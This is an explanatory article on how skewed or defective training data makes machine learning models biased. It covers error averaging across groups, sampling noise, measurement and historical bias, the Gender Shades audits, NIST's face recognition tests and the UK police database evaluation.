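# How Skewed Training Data Makes AI Models Biased

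## How training data shapes a model and how it can be skewed

A machine learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples, called training data, rather than from hand-written rules. To build a model that tells harmless moles from cancerous ones, developers collect photographs of moles, label each one harmless or cancerous, and run a procedure that adjusts the program until its answers mostly match the labels. Language models are built in broadly the same way from text, and image generators from captioned pictures. When the training data leaves some people out, records wrong answers about them or ties them to stereotypes, the model can treat those people worse.

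Researchers call this algorithmic bias. Abeba Birhane's entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines it broadly as disparate performance or outcomes that follow race, gender or some other attribute, which includes inaccuracy as well as prejudice. As early as 1996, Friedman and Nissenbaum distinguished bias that a computer system inherits from society, bias that comes from technical constraints, and bias that appears only once people use the system. Wider attention came in 2016, when ProPublica journalists reported that an algorithm widely used in the United States to predict reoffending was biased against racial minorities. People came to sum up the problem as "bias in, bias out", but Birhane lists the belief that data is the only cause among the field's myths.

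Bias in a model can mean either a performance gap or a stereotyped association. A performance gap is a difference between groups in how often a model errs, as when a speech recogniser mishears people with a foreign accent more often than native speakers. A stereotyped association is a link that a model makes between a group and a trait, role or topic. Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, give the example of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words. Embeddings learned from Google News text placed "doctor" nearer to "man" than to "woman".

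Performance gaps and stereotyped associations need different tests. Anyone with the correct answers can find a performance gap by counting mistakes for each group. A stereotyped association may involve no mistake, since the news text did use the words that way. The harms also differ, but they can overlap. Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, borrow a distinction between allocative harm, where people lose a loan or a job, and representational harm, where a system stigmatises or stereotypes them. A stereotyped association can cause both. Chouldechova and Roth point out that if a recruiter's search tool relies on embeddings that tie a job to men, it may rank male applicants above equally qualified women.

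### The average and the weight of each group

A model contains adjustable numbers, from a handful in a simple model to billions in a large language model. Training searches for good values by repeatedly running the model on the training examples, scoring each answer with a loss function (a rule that turns a wrong answer into a penalty), and shifting the numbers in the direction that lowers the average penalty. The simplest loss function gives one point for a wrong answer and none for a right one, so the average penalty is the error rate. Developers mostly use smoother penalties because nobody has an efficient general method for minimising the number of mistakes directly.

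An average over everybody is also a weighted average over groups. Sort the examples by group and it becomes:

R = sum over groups of (share of group g) × (error on group g)

R is the overall error, or "risk" in the technical literature. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) gives the same identity using each group's share of the population that the model will serve. Training instead uses each group's share of the data. These shares can differ a good deal, in which case training minimises the average error for a population with the wrong mix of groups.

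If group A supplies 90% of the examples and group B 10%, cutting A's error by one point lowers the average error nine times as much as cutting B's by one point. Chouldechova and Roth illustrate this with college admissions. In their example, the majority hires SAT tutors, takes the exam several times and reports the best score, while the minority does none of this. The same score then means something different in each group. A model that ignores group membership and cannot fit both groups will fit the majority because it is larger.

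The average also hides how errors are distributed across groups. Moritz Hardt's 2014 essay *How big data is unfair* describes a classifier that sorts user names into real and fake with 5% error overall. That 5% could be the unavoidable uncertainty of the task, or it could equally come from a model that is wrong about half of the ethnic-minority names and right about all other names. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "representation disparity" for low average error combined with high error for a small group.

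Training a model to minimize error can also produce stereotyped associations. Suppose nine out of ten nurses in a body of text are women, and a model must choose a pronoun for a nurse with no other clue. Choosing "she" every time gives 10% error, while choosing "she" nine times in ten, to match the text, gives 18%. The model therefore minimizes error by never writing "he", which turns a 90% skew in the data into a 100% skew in the output. This is an instance of bias amplification. A system that draws its words at random from well-estimated probabilities would stay at 90%. More text of the same kind would only reinforce the pattern.

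### One cut-off for two groups

The shares in the formula matter only when no single setting of the model suits everybody. In an invented example of this, a medical test gives scores from 0 to 100, spread evenly over that range in both group A and group B. Members of group A are ill if they score above 50, and members of group B if they score above 40. The model's only input is the score, and its only adjustable number is the cut-off above which it reports illness.

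A cut-off between 40 and 50 produces false alarms for healthy members of group A who score between the cut-off and 50, and misses ill members of group B who score between 40 and the cut-off. Raising it by one point prevents false alarms for 1% of A but leads to missed illness in another 1% of B. Moving the cut-off further below 40 or further above 50 adds errors in both groups, so only values from 40 to 50 need to be considered.

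| Cut-off | A: healthy but reported ill | B: ill but missed | Overall error, 90% A and 10% B | Overall error, equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10% | 0% | 9% | 5% |
| 45 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 50 | 0% | 10% | 1% | 5% |

When 90% of the data comes from group A and 10% from group B, the best cut-off is 50. It produces no errors in group A, but 10% of group B are ill and missed. Since 60% of group B are ill, the test misses one in six of the ill people in that group. The overall error is 1%, so a developer who looked only at that figure would think the test works well.

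If the data are balanced so that A and B supply equal numbers, gains in one group exactly cancel losses in the other, and every cut-off from 40 to 50 gives the same overall error of 5%. Balancing removes A's advantage but doesn't determine which group bears the error. The cut-off the search settles on depends on its starting point or on a few stray examples. Hashimoto and colleagues describe the same effect in a textbook problem, estimating a median for two groups. When the groups are equal in size, there is no unique best answer, but if one group is even slightly larger, the answer jumps to the one that suits that group.

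Something other than the data's makeup has to break the tie, such as the loss function or the goal. If the penalty grew with the square of the distance between the cut-off and each group's true boundary, the best cut-off would move smoothly with the shares, to 49 with 90% A and to 45 with equal shares. *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) proposes a different goal, minimising the largest group error instead of the average, which here also gives 45, with 5% error in each group. In general, no group ends up worse off under this goal than it would if error rates were forced to be equal. Hashimoto and colleagues developed a version that works without group labels by giving extra weight to examples with high loss.

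In a population that is actually 90% A, a cut-off of 45 raises the overall error from 1% to 5%. Equal error rates also don't mean equal harm, because a misclassified healthy person in A gets an unnecessary follow-up, while a misclassified ill person in B is sent home.

The tie also disappears if the model can use a separate cut-off for each group, 50 for A and 40 for B, and both errors then fall to zero. Using separate cut-offs is a choice of model design, which means everything developers decide apart from the data. It requires information about which group each case belongs to and enough examples of B to find the cut-off of 40.

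Separate cut-offs require knowing each person's group, but Hardt notes that people may object to a system that tests for a protected attribute and acts on it, and that minority groups overlap and have unclear boundaries. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (2018) takes from employment discrimination law the distinction between treatment disparity, where a system formally treats groups differently, and impact disparity, where outcomes differ regardless of intention. Separate cut-offs use treatment disparity to remove impact disparity. Hardt also observes that leaving group membership out of the inputs may not prevent the model from using it, since other variables together often reveal race or gender.

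Hiding the group from a model can backfire for a mathematical reason. In *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) examine methods that strip demographic information from a model's internal representation, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. If those numbers have the same distribution in both groups, the model must predict illness equally often in both. The two groups' error rates then add up to at least the difference between their true illness rates. In the cut-off example, half of A and 60% of B are ill, and the error rates sum to exactly this minimum, ten points, in every row of the table. The errors may be split between the groups or fall entirely on one. When Parikh and colleagues removed the group information on a benchmark called Dutch, the gap in error rates rose from 0.05 to 0.31. The model's ability to rank cases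 correctly fell from 0.90 to 0.71, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.

### Fewer examples, less certain estimates

The example so far assumes that the developers know where illness begins in each group, but in practice they estimate it from a sample, and smaller samples give less certain estimates. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, which is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. For an average, it shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. With 9,000 people from A and 1,000 from B, the estimate for B is about three times as uncertain, because A's sample is nine times as large and the square root of nine is three. An estimate of the illness rate would typically be off by about half a percentage point in A and one and a half points in B.

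Sampling noise and averaging both hurt small groups, and people often confuse them, but adding data in the same proportions reduces only sampling noise. If the whole dataset grows a hundredfold, to 900,000 and 100,000, the standard errors in both groups fall tenfold. The best single cut-off is still 50, and the model still misses 10% of B.

If the groups are instead balanced at a fixed total, with 5,000 examples from each, the typical error in B's illness rate drops from about 1.5 points to 0.7, while A's rises from about 0.5 to 0.7. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much the predictions for A relied on the removed examples, and on whether what the model learns from one group applies to the other. Hardt likewise argues that less data means worse predictions for a minority only to the extent that what the model learned from the general population fails to transfer.

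### Bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, put these pieces into one formula. Imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh sample of the same size, and noting its typical prediction for each person. The error on a group then splits into three parts:

error on group = noise + bias + variance

Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the available variables. Bias, in the statistical sense used here, is the error of the typical prediction relative to that best predictor. Variance is the error that arises because individual models' predictions differ from the typical one. The performance gap between two groups is the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance, which can partly cancel each other out.

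More examples of the same kind reduce variance but not noise. Reducing noise requires new variables, and reducing a difference in bias requires a more flexible model. In the cut-off example, the model misses 10% of B entirely because of bias. There is no noise, because the score and the group together determine illness exactly, and with unlimited data there would be no variance either. For yes-or-no predictions, variance can sometimes reduce error. Where the typical prediction is wrong, variation around it sometimes produces the right answer, so variance there counts as negative and removing it increases the error.

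Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between groups, no model can close the gap on average without new information, unless the developer adds bias or variance. That would mean making predictions worse for the better-off group. They regard this as hard to justify in settings like intensive care, and argue for first checking whether better data would close the gap.

Chen and colleagues used census records to train models to predict whether a person earned over $50,000. The models missed 45% of the women who did and 39% of the men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 examples cut the gap in miss rates by 40%. But from curves fitted to their results, they estimated that even unlimited data of the same kind would leave a gap of about 4 percentage points in misses and about 8 in false alarms. Among managers and executives, the models missed 41% of high-earning women and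 16% of high-earning men. The researchers suspect that the recorded variables explain men's pay in those jobs better than women's. If so, finer job categories would help more than additional records.

The largest group in a dataset does not always get the most accurate predictions. When a model predicted deaths from the hospital notes of 25,879 intensive-care patients, its error was lowest for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4% of the sample, even though 71% were White. In a third dataset, of book reviews, prediction error was higher for books by women (0.36) than for books by men (0.22), and the estimates suggested that collecting more reviews of books by the less represented gender might remove the gap entirely.

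### How error falls as the data grows

Chen and colleagues fitted each group's error with a curve that falls as that group's own sample grows and then flattens out. Rolf and colleagues added a term for everybody else's data:

error on group g ≈ σ² × n_g^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + δ

Here n_g is the number of examples from group g and n is the total number. The exponents p and q determine how fast error falls as n_g and n grow. σ and τ set how much error each kind of data can remove, and δ is the error that remains no matter how much data is added. σ, τ and δ can differ from group to group.

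A simple case shows why both terms are needed. Suppose that income rises with years of schooling at the same rate in two groups, but from different starting levels. Examples from either group help to estimate the shared rate, so that part of the error shrinks with n. Only examples from group g help to estimate its starting level, so that part shrinks with n_g. If group membership is irrelevant to the prediction and the model accounts for this correctly, σ is zero and the mix of groups makes no difference. If developers train a separate model for each group, τ is zero and neither group benefits from the other's data. When Chen and colleagues tried separate models in preliminary tests, the error rose in both groups because each model had fewer examples to learn from.

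Rolf and colleagues use the formula to show that when groups differ only in size, even a developer who cares only about overall error should oversample small groups. The best share for each group is proportional to its population share raised to the power 1/(p+1). With p = 1 and a population of 90% A and 10% B, the best training set is 25% B. The first few thousand examples of a group improve a model more than the next few thousand, and up to a point this outweighs the group's small weight in the overall error.

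Fitting the formula to five datasets gave different results for how much a group's own examples and those of other groups matter. For photographs of animals and vehicles, results depended almost entirely on a group's own examples, and doubling them cut the corresponding term by around 30%. For women in census income data, the fitted exponent was so small that doubling their number would cut the term by about 1%. In skin-lesion images, data on younger patients did little for patients aged 55 and over, but data on the older patients did help the younger ones.

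These figures are uncertain. Rolf and colleagues warn that quite different parameter values fit the same points. They also tried using the formula to choose the mix of genres for a larger collection, based on a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews, half history and half fantasy. On average, the resulting mix led to lower error on whichever genre the model did worse on than equal shares or population shares did. But across ten pilot samples, the recommended share for one genre in a set of 40,000 reviews ranged from almost nothing to 82%.

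Developers who cannot collect more data often reweight what they have, so that each example from a group with a tenth of its proper share counts ten times. This fixes the averaging problem by restoring the right shares in R, but it doesn't remove sampling noise. If a group has only a thousand people in the data, reweighting adds no new people, and any unusual members also count ten times. In experiments by Rolf and colleagues, reweighting helped most when a group was nearly absent and much less once the mix was reasonable. It increased the error on the book reviews. They conclude that the makeup of the dataset affected performance more consistently than reweighting did.

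Adding more data can make a model perform worse. Of the 16,965 skin images in one model's full training set, 7,401 came from a single study that contained only benign lesions. Leaving that study out raised the model's score on the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905.

The formula gives no way to tell in advance which groups need their own data. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) later examined this problem by continuing to train partly trained models on eleven versions of each dataset, varying a group's share from 0% to 100% while keeping the total fixed. For some groups, the models performed as well with no examples from the group as with only examples from it. For others the share mattered, and accuracy on images from one source of skin images fell by almost 10% when the further training left that source out. Neither a group's scarcity in the earlier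 training nor the model's poor initial performance on it predicted which groups would gain. The power-law curves of Rolf and colleagues were too unstable to use here, so Alloula and colleagues used straight lines instead.

Their own explanation is that a group's share of the training data matters more the further apart the model places the groups internally when the correct answer is the same. In a toy experiment, a model learns to tell odd digits from even ones in pictures where the digits are red or green. Colour is irrelevant to the task and the model handles red and green digits alike, so it still classifies green digits well after further training on only red ones. The task does depend on which digit is shown, and accuracy on digits under 5 drops sharply as their share of the training data falls. The same pattern held, with varying strength, for chest X-rays, skin images and online comments.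 In two large radiology models, balancing the data by gender or race had little effect, while balancing it by the way the image was taken raised average group accuracy by two or three points.

*The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) reaches a related conclusion from theory. When one predictor is fitted to two groups, examples from either group can improve its predictions for both. If the groups' input variables have the same covariance, limited data adds the same amount of error for each group, even when one supplied far fewer examples. This added error differs between the groups when their inputs are distributed differently.

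These findings weaken the simple rule that the smaller group always needs a larger share, but they do not abolish it. The effects that Alloula and colleagues measured were often modest, the groupings were coarse (white and non-white, for instance), and most of the tests started with a model already trained on the same kind of data. Alloula and colleagues also warn against using the result as an excuse to stop investing in data on marginalised groups.

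### Defects in the data

The explanation above assumes that the examples are correct. Suresh and Guttag start with two stories, one in which this assumption holds and one in which it fails. In the first, a medical researcher trains a model on hospital records to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses them more often in women. She suspects that the data contains too few such cases, so she adds records of women who had heart attacks and retrains the model, which then performs better for women. In the second, a colleague who is hiring laboratory technicians trains a model to predict suitability from résumés, using ratings by human assessors as the correct answers. The model rates women as suitable much less often than men. He also adds many more examples of women, but the model does not improve, because the problem is in the ratings and the new examples are rated the same way.

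Suresh and Guttag's framework names the defects so that people can tell such cases apart. The heart-attack model had representation bias, meaning that its training data included too few examples of some people for it to work well on them. Suresh and Guttag describe several ways this can happen. Developers may collect data on a different population from the one they serve, such as people in Boston when the users live in Indianapolis, or people who lived in Boston thirty years ago when the users live there now. They may sample the right population perfectly and still have few examples of a small group, such as pregnant people among adults aged 18 to 40. Or they may sample unevenly, as when the only records of an infection come from patients who seemed ill enough to test. ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures meant to cover natural images in general, took about 45% of its pictures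 from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India.

The hiring model suffered from measurement bias, which occurs when developers choose or record the wrong quantities. Usually this involves a proxy label, a recorded quantity used in place of the one that matters, such as the cost of medical care in place of illness. A proxy can be too crude for everyone, as when grade average is used to measure a student's success. The problem is more insidious when the proxy's error differs between groups. If managers inspect one factory more often than another, they will find more mistakes there even if the work is equally good. Software that predicts reoffending learns from arrests, and police arrest more people where they patrol more. Diagnoses have the same weakness if doctors miss a condition more often in some groups of patients.

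Unlike the other kinds of bias, historical bias can arise even when the data is sampled fairly and measured correctly, because the world it records is unfair. Suresh and Guttag's example is again word embeddings. Embeddings learned from a particular decade's text reflect that decade's biases about women and ethnic minorities. Historical bias mainly produces stereotyped associations, while representation bias typically produces a performance gap, though there are exceptions to both.

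More data helped with the heart attacks but not with the hiring because it changes only one of the two steps that produce a dataset. First, someone selects people from the world, and then someone turns each person into recorded variables and a label. Collecting more records changes the selection, but the new people still go through the same recording step. A faulty label therefore stays as faulty as before, and a larger sample only lets the model learn the fault more precisely. Correcting measurement bias requires a better label. Collecting more of the same data doesn't correct historical bias either, but deliberately uneven selection can help, for example by over-sampling pictures or sentences that run against the stereotype. That requires deciding what the data ought to look like, and Chouldechova and Roth say that any such correction rests on assumptions that cannot come from the data.

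Suresh and Guttag list four more sources of harm that lie outside the training data. Aggregation bias comes from using one model for groups in which the same input means different things, as in the cut-off example. Learning bias occurs when choices such as the training objective, or compressing a model to save memory, widen existing gaps. Evaluation bias arises when the test data lacks the same cases as the training data, so nobody notices what is missing. Deployment bias arises when people use a system for something other than its purpose. Sources of harm often occur together. For example, a model with one cut-off and few examples of B has both an aggregation and a representation problem, and fixing only one may not be enough.

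Datasets can also become skewed after a model goes into use. A lender or a parole board learns how things turned out only for the people it approved or released. In predictive policing, a model that learns from arrests sends officers to districts with many past arrests, where they then make more arrests. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated a similar loop among users of a commercial product. Two groups of 1,000 users began with nearly equal accuracy, users left in proportion to the errors they encountered, and the developer retrained the model each round on the remaining users and new arrivals. By chance, one group became very slightly smaller. The next model was slightly less accurate for that group, so more of its members left. The cycle repeated, and after 500 rounds the training data contained almost no one from that group.

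## Face recognition and the people missing from its photographs

Representation bias became the best-known explanation of biased AI largely through *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), a study of software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. Buolamwini and Gebru first examined how researchers tested such software. The standard test for face recognition was LFW, a collection of celebrity photographs that an earlier estimate put at 77.5% male and 83.5% White. One system had scored 97.35% on it, but its developers had not broken the score down by race or gender. Researchers also tended to assemble such collections with face-detection software, so the collections left out people whose faces the software missed.

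Newer test sets were not much more balanced. IJB-A, a US government set of 500 public figures, was meant to be geographically diverse, but Buolamwini and Gebru labelled it by skin type and found that 59.4% of the people were lighter-skinned men and 4.4% were darker-skinned women. In Adience, a set made for gender classification, 86.2% of the people had lighter skin. Unbalanced test sets like these are a source of evaluation bias.

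### A test set of parliamentarians

Buolamwini and Gebru built their own test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. Governments post these portraits under permissive licences, and the pictures are similar in pose and expression. They looked for parliaments near gender parity to get enough women, and took three from Africa (Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and three from northern Europe (Iceland, Finland and Sweden) to get a wide range of skin colour. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of the six Fitzpatrick types, a scale doctors use to judge skin cancer risk. Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker. Buolamwini and Gebru preferred skin type to race because racial categories vary between countries and people within one category can look very different. Women made up 44.6% of the set and darker-skinned people 46.4%.

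In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table shows the share of each group that each product misclassified.

| Classifier | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
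| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

A customer who saw only the last column would have had no idea that the IBM product got one darker-skinned woman in three wrong.

The study provides much stronger evidence that the gap existed than of what caused it. None of the companies disclosed its training data. Buolamwini and Gebru did check whether image quality could explain the gap, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. The South African portraits were comparable in resolution, had the most consistent lighting, and showed 91 lighter-skinned and 346 darker-skinned people. On these portraits alone, Microsoft's classifier made no mistakes with men or lighter-skinned women but misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru concluded that image quality could not fully account for the gap. They also doubted that skin colour alone was responsible,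 since it may be associated with face shapes, or ways of presenting as a man or a woman, that were rarer in the training data.

The Face++ results don't fit a general shortage of dark-skinned faces very well, because that classifier did as well on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men. A shortage of darker-skinned women in particular would fit. A decision threshold that leans towards "male" would also partly fit. As with the cut-off in the medical test, moving the threshold that way reduces mistakes about men but increases mistakes about women, even with the same data. Buolamwini and Gebru complained that customers could not adjust the threshold.

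### What the companies changed

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reports a second test of the products on the same portraits, run in August 2018 after all three companies had released new versions. The difference in error between the best and worst of the four groups had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Nearly all of the improvement was for women and darker-skinned people. No group's error rose much, and overall error fell too. The test also covered products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. Amazon's misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5%, and neither misclassified any lighter-skinned men.

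This sequence of events made the data explanation much more persuasive. IBM said that AI systems are only as good as their training data, Microsoft and Kairos made similar statements, and the accuracy gaps in the audited companies' products shrank. But the companies did not publish their new datasets or say what else they had changed, so outsiders could not separate the effect of better data from that of a new algorithm or training method. *Gender Shades* contains enough information to rebuild the test set, so the companies may also have tuned their products to this kind of portrait. IBM's own version of the test gave an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its classifier was more than 99% confident.

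All these error rates are for products from 2017 and 2018, so they don't measure the accuracy of gender classifiers today. IBM has since left the market. The rates measure errors in classifying gender, although people have often cited them as error rates for face recognition.

### Classifying one face and matching two

A gender classifier takes one photograph and picks one of two answers its developers fixed in advance. A face recognition system compares two photographs and estimates whether they show the same person, usually someone who was not in its training data. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) complained that critics were using gender classification results to condemn face recognition. They work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests software that companies submit, and they set out to measure the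 equivalent gaps for recognition.

A face recognition system first finds the face in a picture, then uses a neural network to turn it into a list of numbers. Training adjusts the network on labelled photographs of many people until pictures of the same person give similar lists and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones. To compare two faces, the system computes a similarity score for their lists and declares a match if the score reaches a threshold. A phone compares its owner's stored face with the one in front of it (one-to-one matching), while police compare one picture with a database (one-to-many).

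Face recognition systems can make two kinds of errors. A false match, or false positive, occurs when the system treats two different people as the same person, and the false match rate is how often this happens when it compares different people. A miss, or false negative, occurs when the system fails to recognize that two pictures show the same person. After a miss at a phone or passport gate, the person has to try again, but a false match in a police search can put an innocent person under suspicion.

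Under-representation could plausibly raise the false match rate. If few people from some group appear in the training photographs, the average penalty barely rises when the network gives different people in that group similar lists of numbers. Strangers from that group then get higher similarity scores, and more of them pass a threshold that is the same for everybody. Even a modest shift in scores can produce a huge ratio between two groups' false match rates, because operators set thresholds so that false matches are very rare. Suppose that strangers' scores follow a bell curve and the threshold lies four standard deviations above the average, where about 3 pairs in 100,000 match falsely. If one group's scores are one standard deviation higher, its rate becomes about 135 in 100,000, or 43 times as high.

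### NIST's test of 189 algorithms

Grother and colleagues tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from US mugshots, applications for visas and immigration benefits, and border crossings. Only the mugshots were labeled by race, so for the rest the researchers used country of birth as a substitute and included only 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

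False match rates often varied between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. The rates on the good-quality application photographs were highest for people from East Asia and from West and East Africa, and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. When comparing strangers of the same sex and country, one algorithm falsely matched 4.6 in 100,000 Polish pairs and 240 in 100,000 Vietnamese pairs. American Indians had the highest rates in the mugshots. Women had rates two to five times those of men, and children and old people had higher rates than the middle-aged. Misses varied much less, usually by less than a factor of three, and the groups with more misses depended on the algorithm.

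Earlier tests probably understated the problem because they often paired strangers at random. Two random people usually differ in age, sex or origin, which makes them easy to tell apart. When Grother and colleagues paired strangers of the same sex, age group and country, the false match rate in every country rose more than tenfold.

The gaps were common but not universal. Several developers, including the French company Idemia and the Japanese company NEC, submitted one-to-many algorithms whose false positive rates showed no detectable difference between groups. NIST noted in its summary that the fairest algorithms in such searches were also among the most accurate. Some faces get high scores against everybody, and developers of one-to-many systems can correct for this without new training data by using the database being searched, which one-to-one systems lack.

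### Algorithms from China

One of NIST's results comes close to an experiment on training data. Algorithms from American developers had high false match rates on Asian faces, but a number of algorithms from Chinese developers did not, and some of those had lower rates on East Asian faces than on White ones. Grother and colleagues' examples include algorithms from Dahua, Yitu, Tencent and the Japanese company Toshiba.

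Every algorithm processed the same photographs. If the false matches had come from the way officials photographed East Asian applicants, or from East Asian faces being inherently harder to tell apart, the Chinese algorithms would have produced them too. The cause therefore lay in something that developers did. Training data is the obvious candidate, since a company in China probably has far more photographs of East Asian people than a company in the United States. Patrick Grother called the results "an encouraging sign that more diverse training data may produce more equitable outcomes". Researchers had noticed a similar pattern in 2011.

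These results do not prove that training data caused the differences, however. NIST received finished algorithms, never saw the training sets, and did not try to explain its results. The developer's country is a proxy for the makeup of the data, but it could equally be a proxy for other things. A company whose customers are mostly East Asian would soon notice false matches among them in its own tests. It might respond by collecting more photographs, but it might also change the training objective or choose the candidate model that best tells East Asian faces apart. A comparison between countries cannot distinguish the effects of these changes. To isolate the effect of the data, researchers have since trained the same architecture on different mixtures of faces.

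The comparison also doesn't explain why the false match rate was higher for women across algorithms and datasets, whichever country the developer was in. Perhaps every developer had too few photographs of women, which would not be surprising given that most of the photographs in LFW were of men, but nothing in NIST's data shows that they did.

### What a bad photograph can do

Poor lighting can produce a performance gap even if the training data is balanced. A camera on automatic usually sets its exposure for the whole scene. If a dark-skinned person stands against a bright wall, the camera lets in too little light for the face and records it in a narrow band of dark tones, where noise and file compression destroy much of the detail. The network cannot recover that detail, so it computes a rather different list of numbers from a better picture of the same person, and the system misses the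 match. Too much light also loses detail in very fair skin, and a fixed camera catches very tall or very short people at an awkward angle.

Grother and colleagues found signs in 2019 that the way photographs are taken affects miss rates. Police take mugshots with a standardised set-up meant to give good pictures of people of every race, and in these Black people had the lowest miss rates of any group. Border officers work faster and with less control over the light, and in their pictures misses were generally more common for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. The two collections contain different people, and ageing between photographs may have affected the mugshot result. Still, a shortage of Black faces in the training data can't easily explain why Black people had the lowest miss rates in one collection while people born in Africa generally had higher ones in the other.

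NIST currently makes the same distinction between the two kinds of error. Its *FRTE Demographics*, which publishes results for individual algorithms, attributes gaps in misses largely to photography and names under-representation in training as a possible cause of gaps in false matches. The tables, which NIST last updated in March 2025, cover 50 groups defined by region of birth, age and sex, and give the ratio of each algorithm's highest false match rate to its lowest. These rates come from high-quality portraits, so bad lighting cannot be the main reason for the differences. NIST has not measured whether under-representation contributes to them.

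*Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (Geradts, 2026) examined image quality more directly. Geradts, of the Netherlands Forensic Institute, generated pictures of 4,991 artificial people from 18 ancestry groups, made some of the pictures look like security-camera footage, and ran them through one commercial and seven open-source systems. Results for the artificial passport photographs hardly differed between groups. On the degraded images, false matches were two to three times as common as average for people of South Asian, Southeast Asian and Afro-Caribbean ancestry, and almost absent for Europeans.

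Geradts's other results suggest that bad images do not cause the whole problem. Correcting statistically for image quality, age, gender and appearance reduced the effect of ancestry on strangers' scores only from 0.42 to 0.35 standard deviations. On one set of good-quality photographs of real people, the false match rate of the worst-off group was still 6 to 19 times that of the best-off group, depending on the system. The differences on passport pictures may be small partly because Geradts's artificial set left out people whose passport pictures looked too much alike, which removed many potential false matches. The size of the gaps on degraded images is also uncertain, because using a second image generator roughly halved the differences between groups in the strength of evidence that the systems assigned.

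All the systems ranked the groups in much the same order, although their architectures and training data varied. The newest was among the most accurate but no fairer than the others, so NIST's observation that accuracy and fairness go together does not always hold. Geradts also tried adjusting each score by how strongly the face resembled a fixed set of 600 other faces. On real faces at security-camera quality, this cut the ratio of the highest group's false match rate to the lowest group's from 3.2–3.9 to 1.8–2.3, without retraining any of the networks.

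### The British police database

British police use face recognition to compare a picture of an unknown suspect with more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. In December 2025 the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, published a test of the software, from the company Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports searches with mostly good-quality pictures of 401 volunteers against about 180,000 custody photographs. The laboratory included equal numbers of Asian, Black and White women and men among the custody photographs, so no group had more potential lookalikes than another.

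Some of the searches were for volunteers who had no picture in the database, so any match was false. The share of these searches that produced a false match depended heavily on the threshold.

| Person in the picture | False match at threshold 0.8 | False match at threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 38.6% |
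| White women | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 8.4% |

These percentages are far higher than NIST's one-to-one rates because each search compares a face with 180,000 others. They are imprecise, since only 60 of the volunteers were Black women. But the differences between White people and the other two groups, and between Black women and Black men, are too large to be due to chance.

A general shortage of Black faces in the training data would not by itself predict such a low rate for Black men at a threshold of 0.8. As with Face++, missing data could explain the results only if Black women in particular were underrepresented, and the laboratory did not examine the training data. The results for Asian volunteers suggest a simpler explanation, that the software gave their faces higher scores overall. At a threshold of 0.9, it found 98% of the Asian volunteers who were in the database,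 91% of the White and 87% of the Black. Higher scores would explain why Asian volunteers had more false matches and fewer misses, but they cannot explain why Black volunteers as a whole had more of both errors than White volunteers. Black volunteers could have had more of both because the network separates Black faces poorly or because their photographs were worse, and most of the pictures had uncontrolled lighting.

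The threshold matters at least as much as the algorithm. At a threshold of 0.9, the software made no false matches for anybody, but it failed to return the right person in about 8% of searches for people who were in the database. With no threshold, it ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, but it also offered candidates when the person was not in the database. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces successfully pressed to keep using a system they knew to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects.

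Whom the police search for also affects who appears on a candidate list. When the laboratory searched for every group equally often, at a threshold of 0.7, Black women made up 37% of the top false candidates and White men 4%. When it reweighted the searches to match the people police arrest, Black women made up 9% and White men 29%. A false match puts at risk someone whose custody photograph is already in the database, not the unknown person in the picture.

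The Cognitec version in the test dates from 2020, and the company has updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office plans to use an Idemia algorithm in a new national service. According to a news story in the AI Incident Database, the ministry says it has bought an algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias, which does not mean the algorithm has no bias. In the Cognitec test, 1.2% of searches for Black women gave a false match at a threshold of 0.85, compared with none for White people, but the laboratory judged the differences at that threshold not statistically significant because there were so few volunteers.

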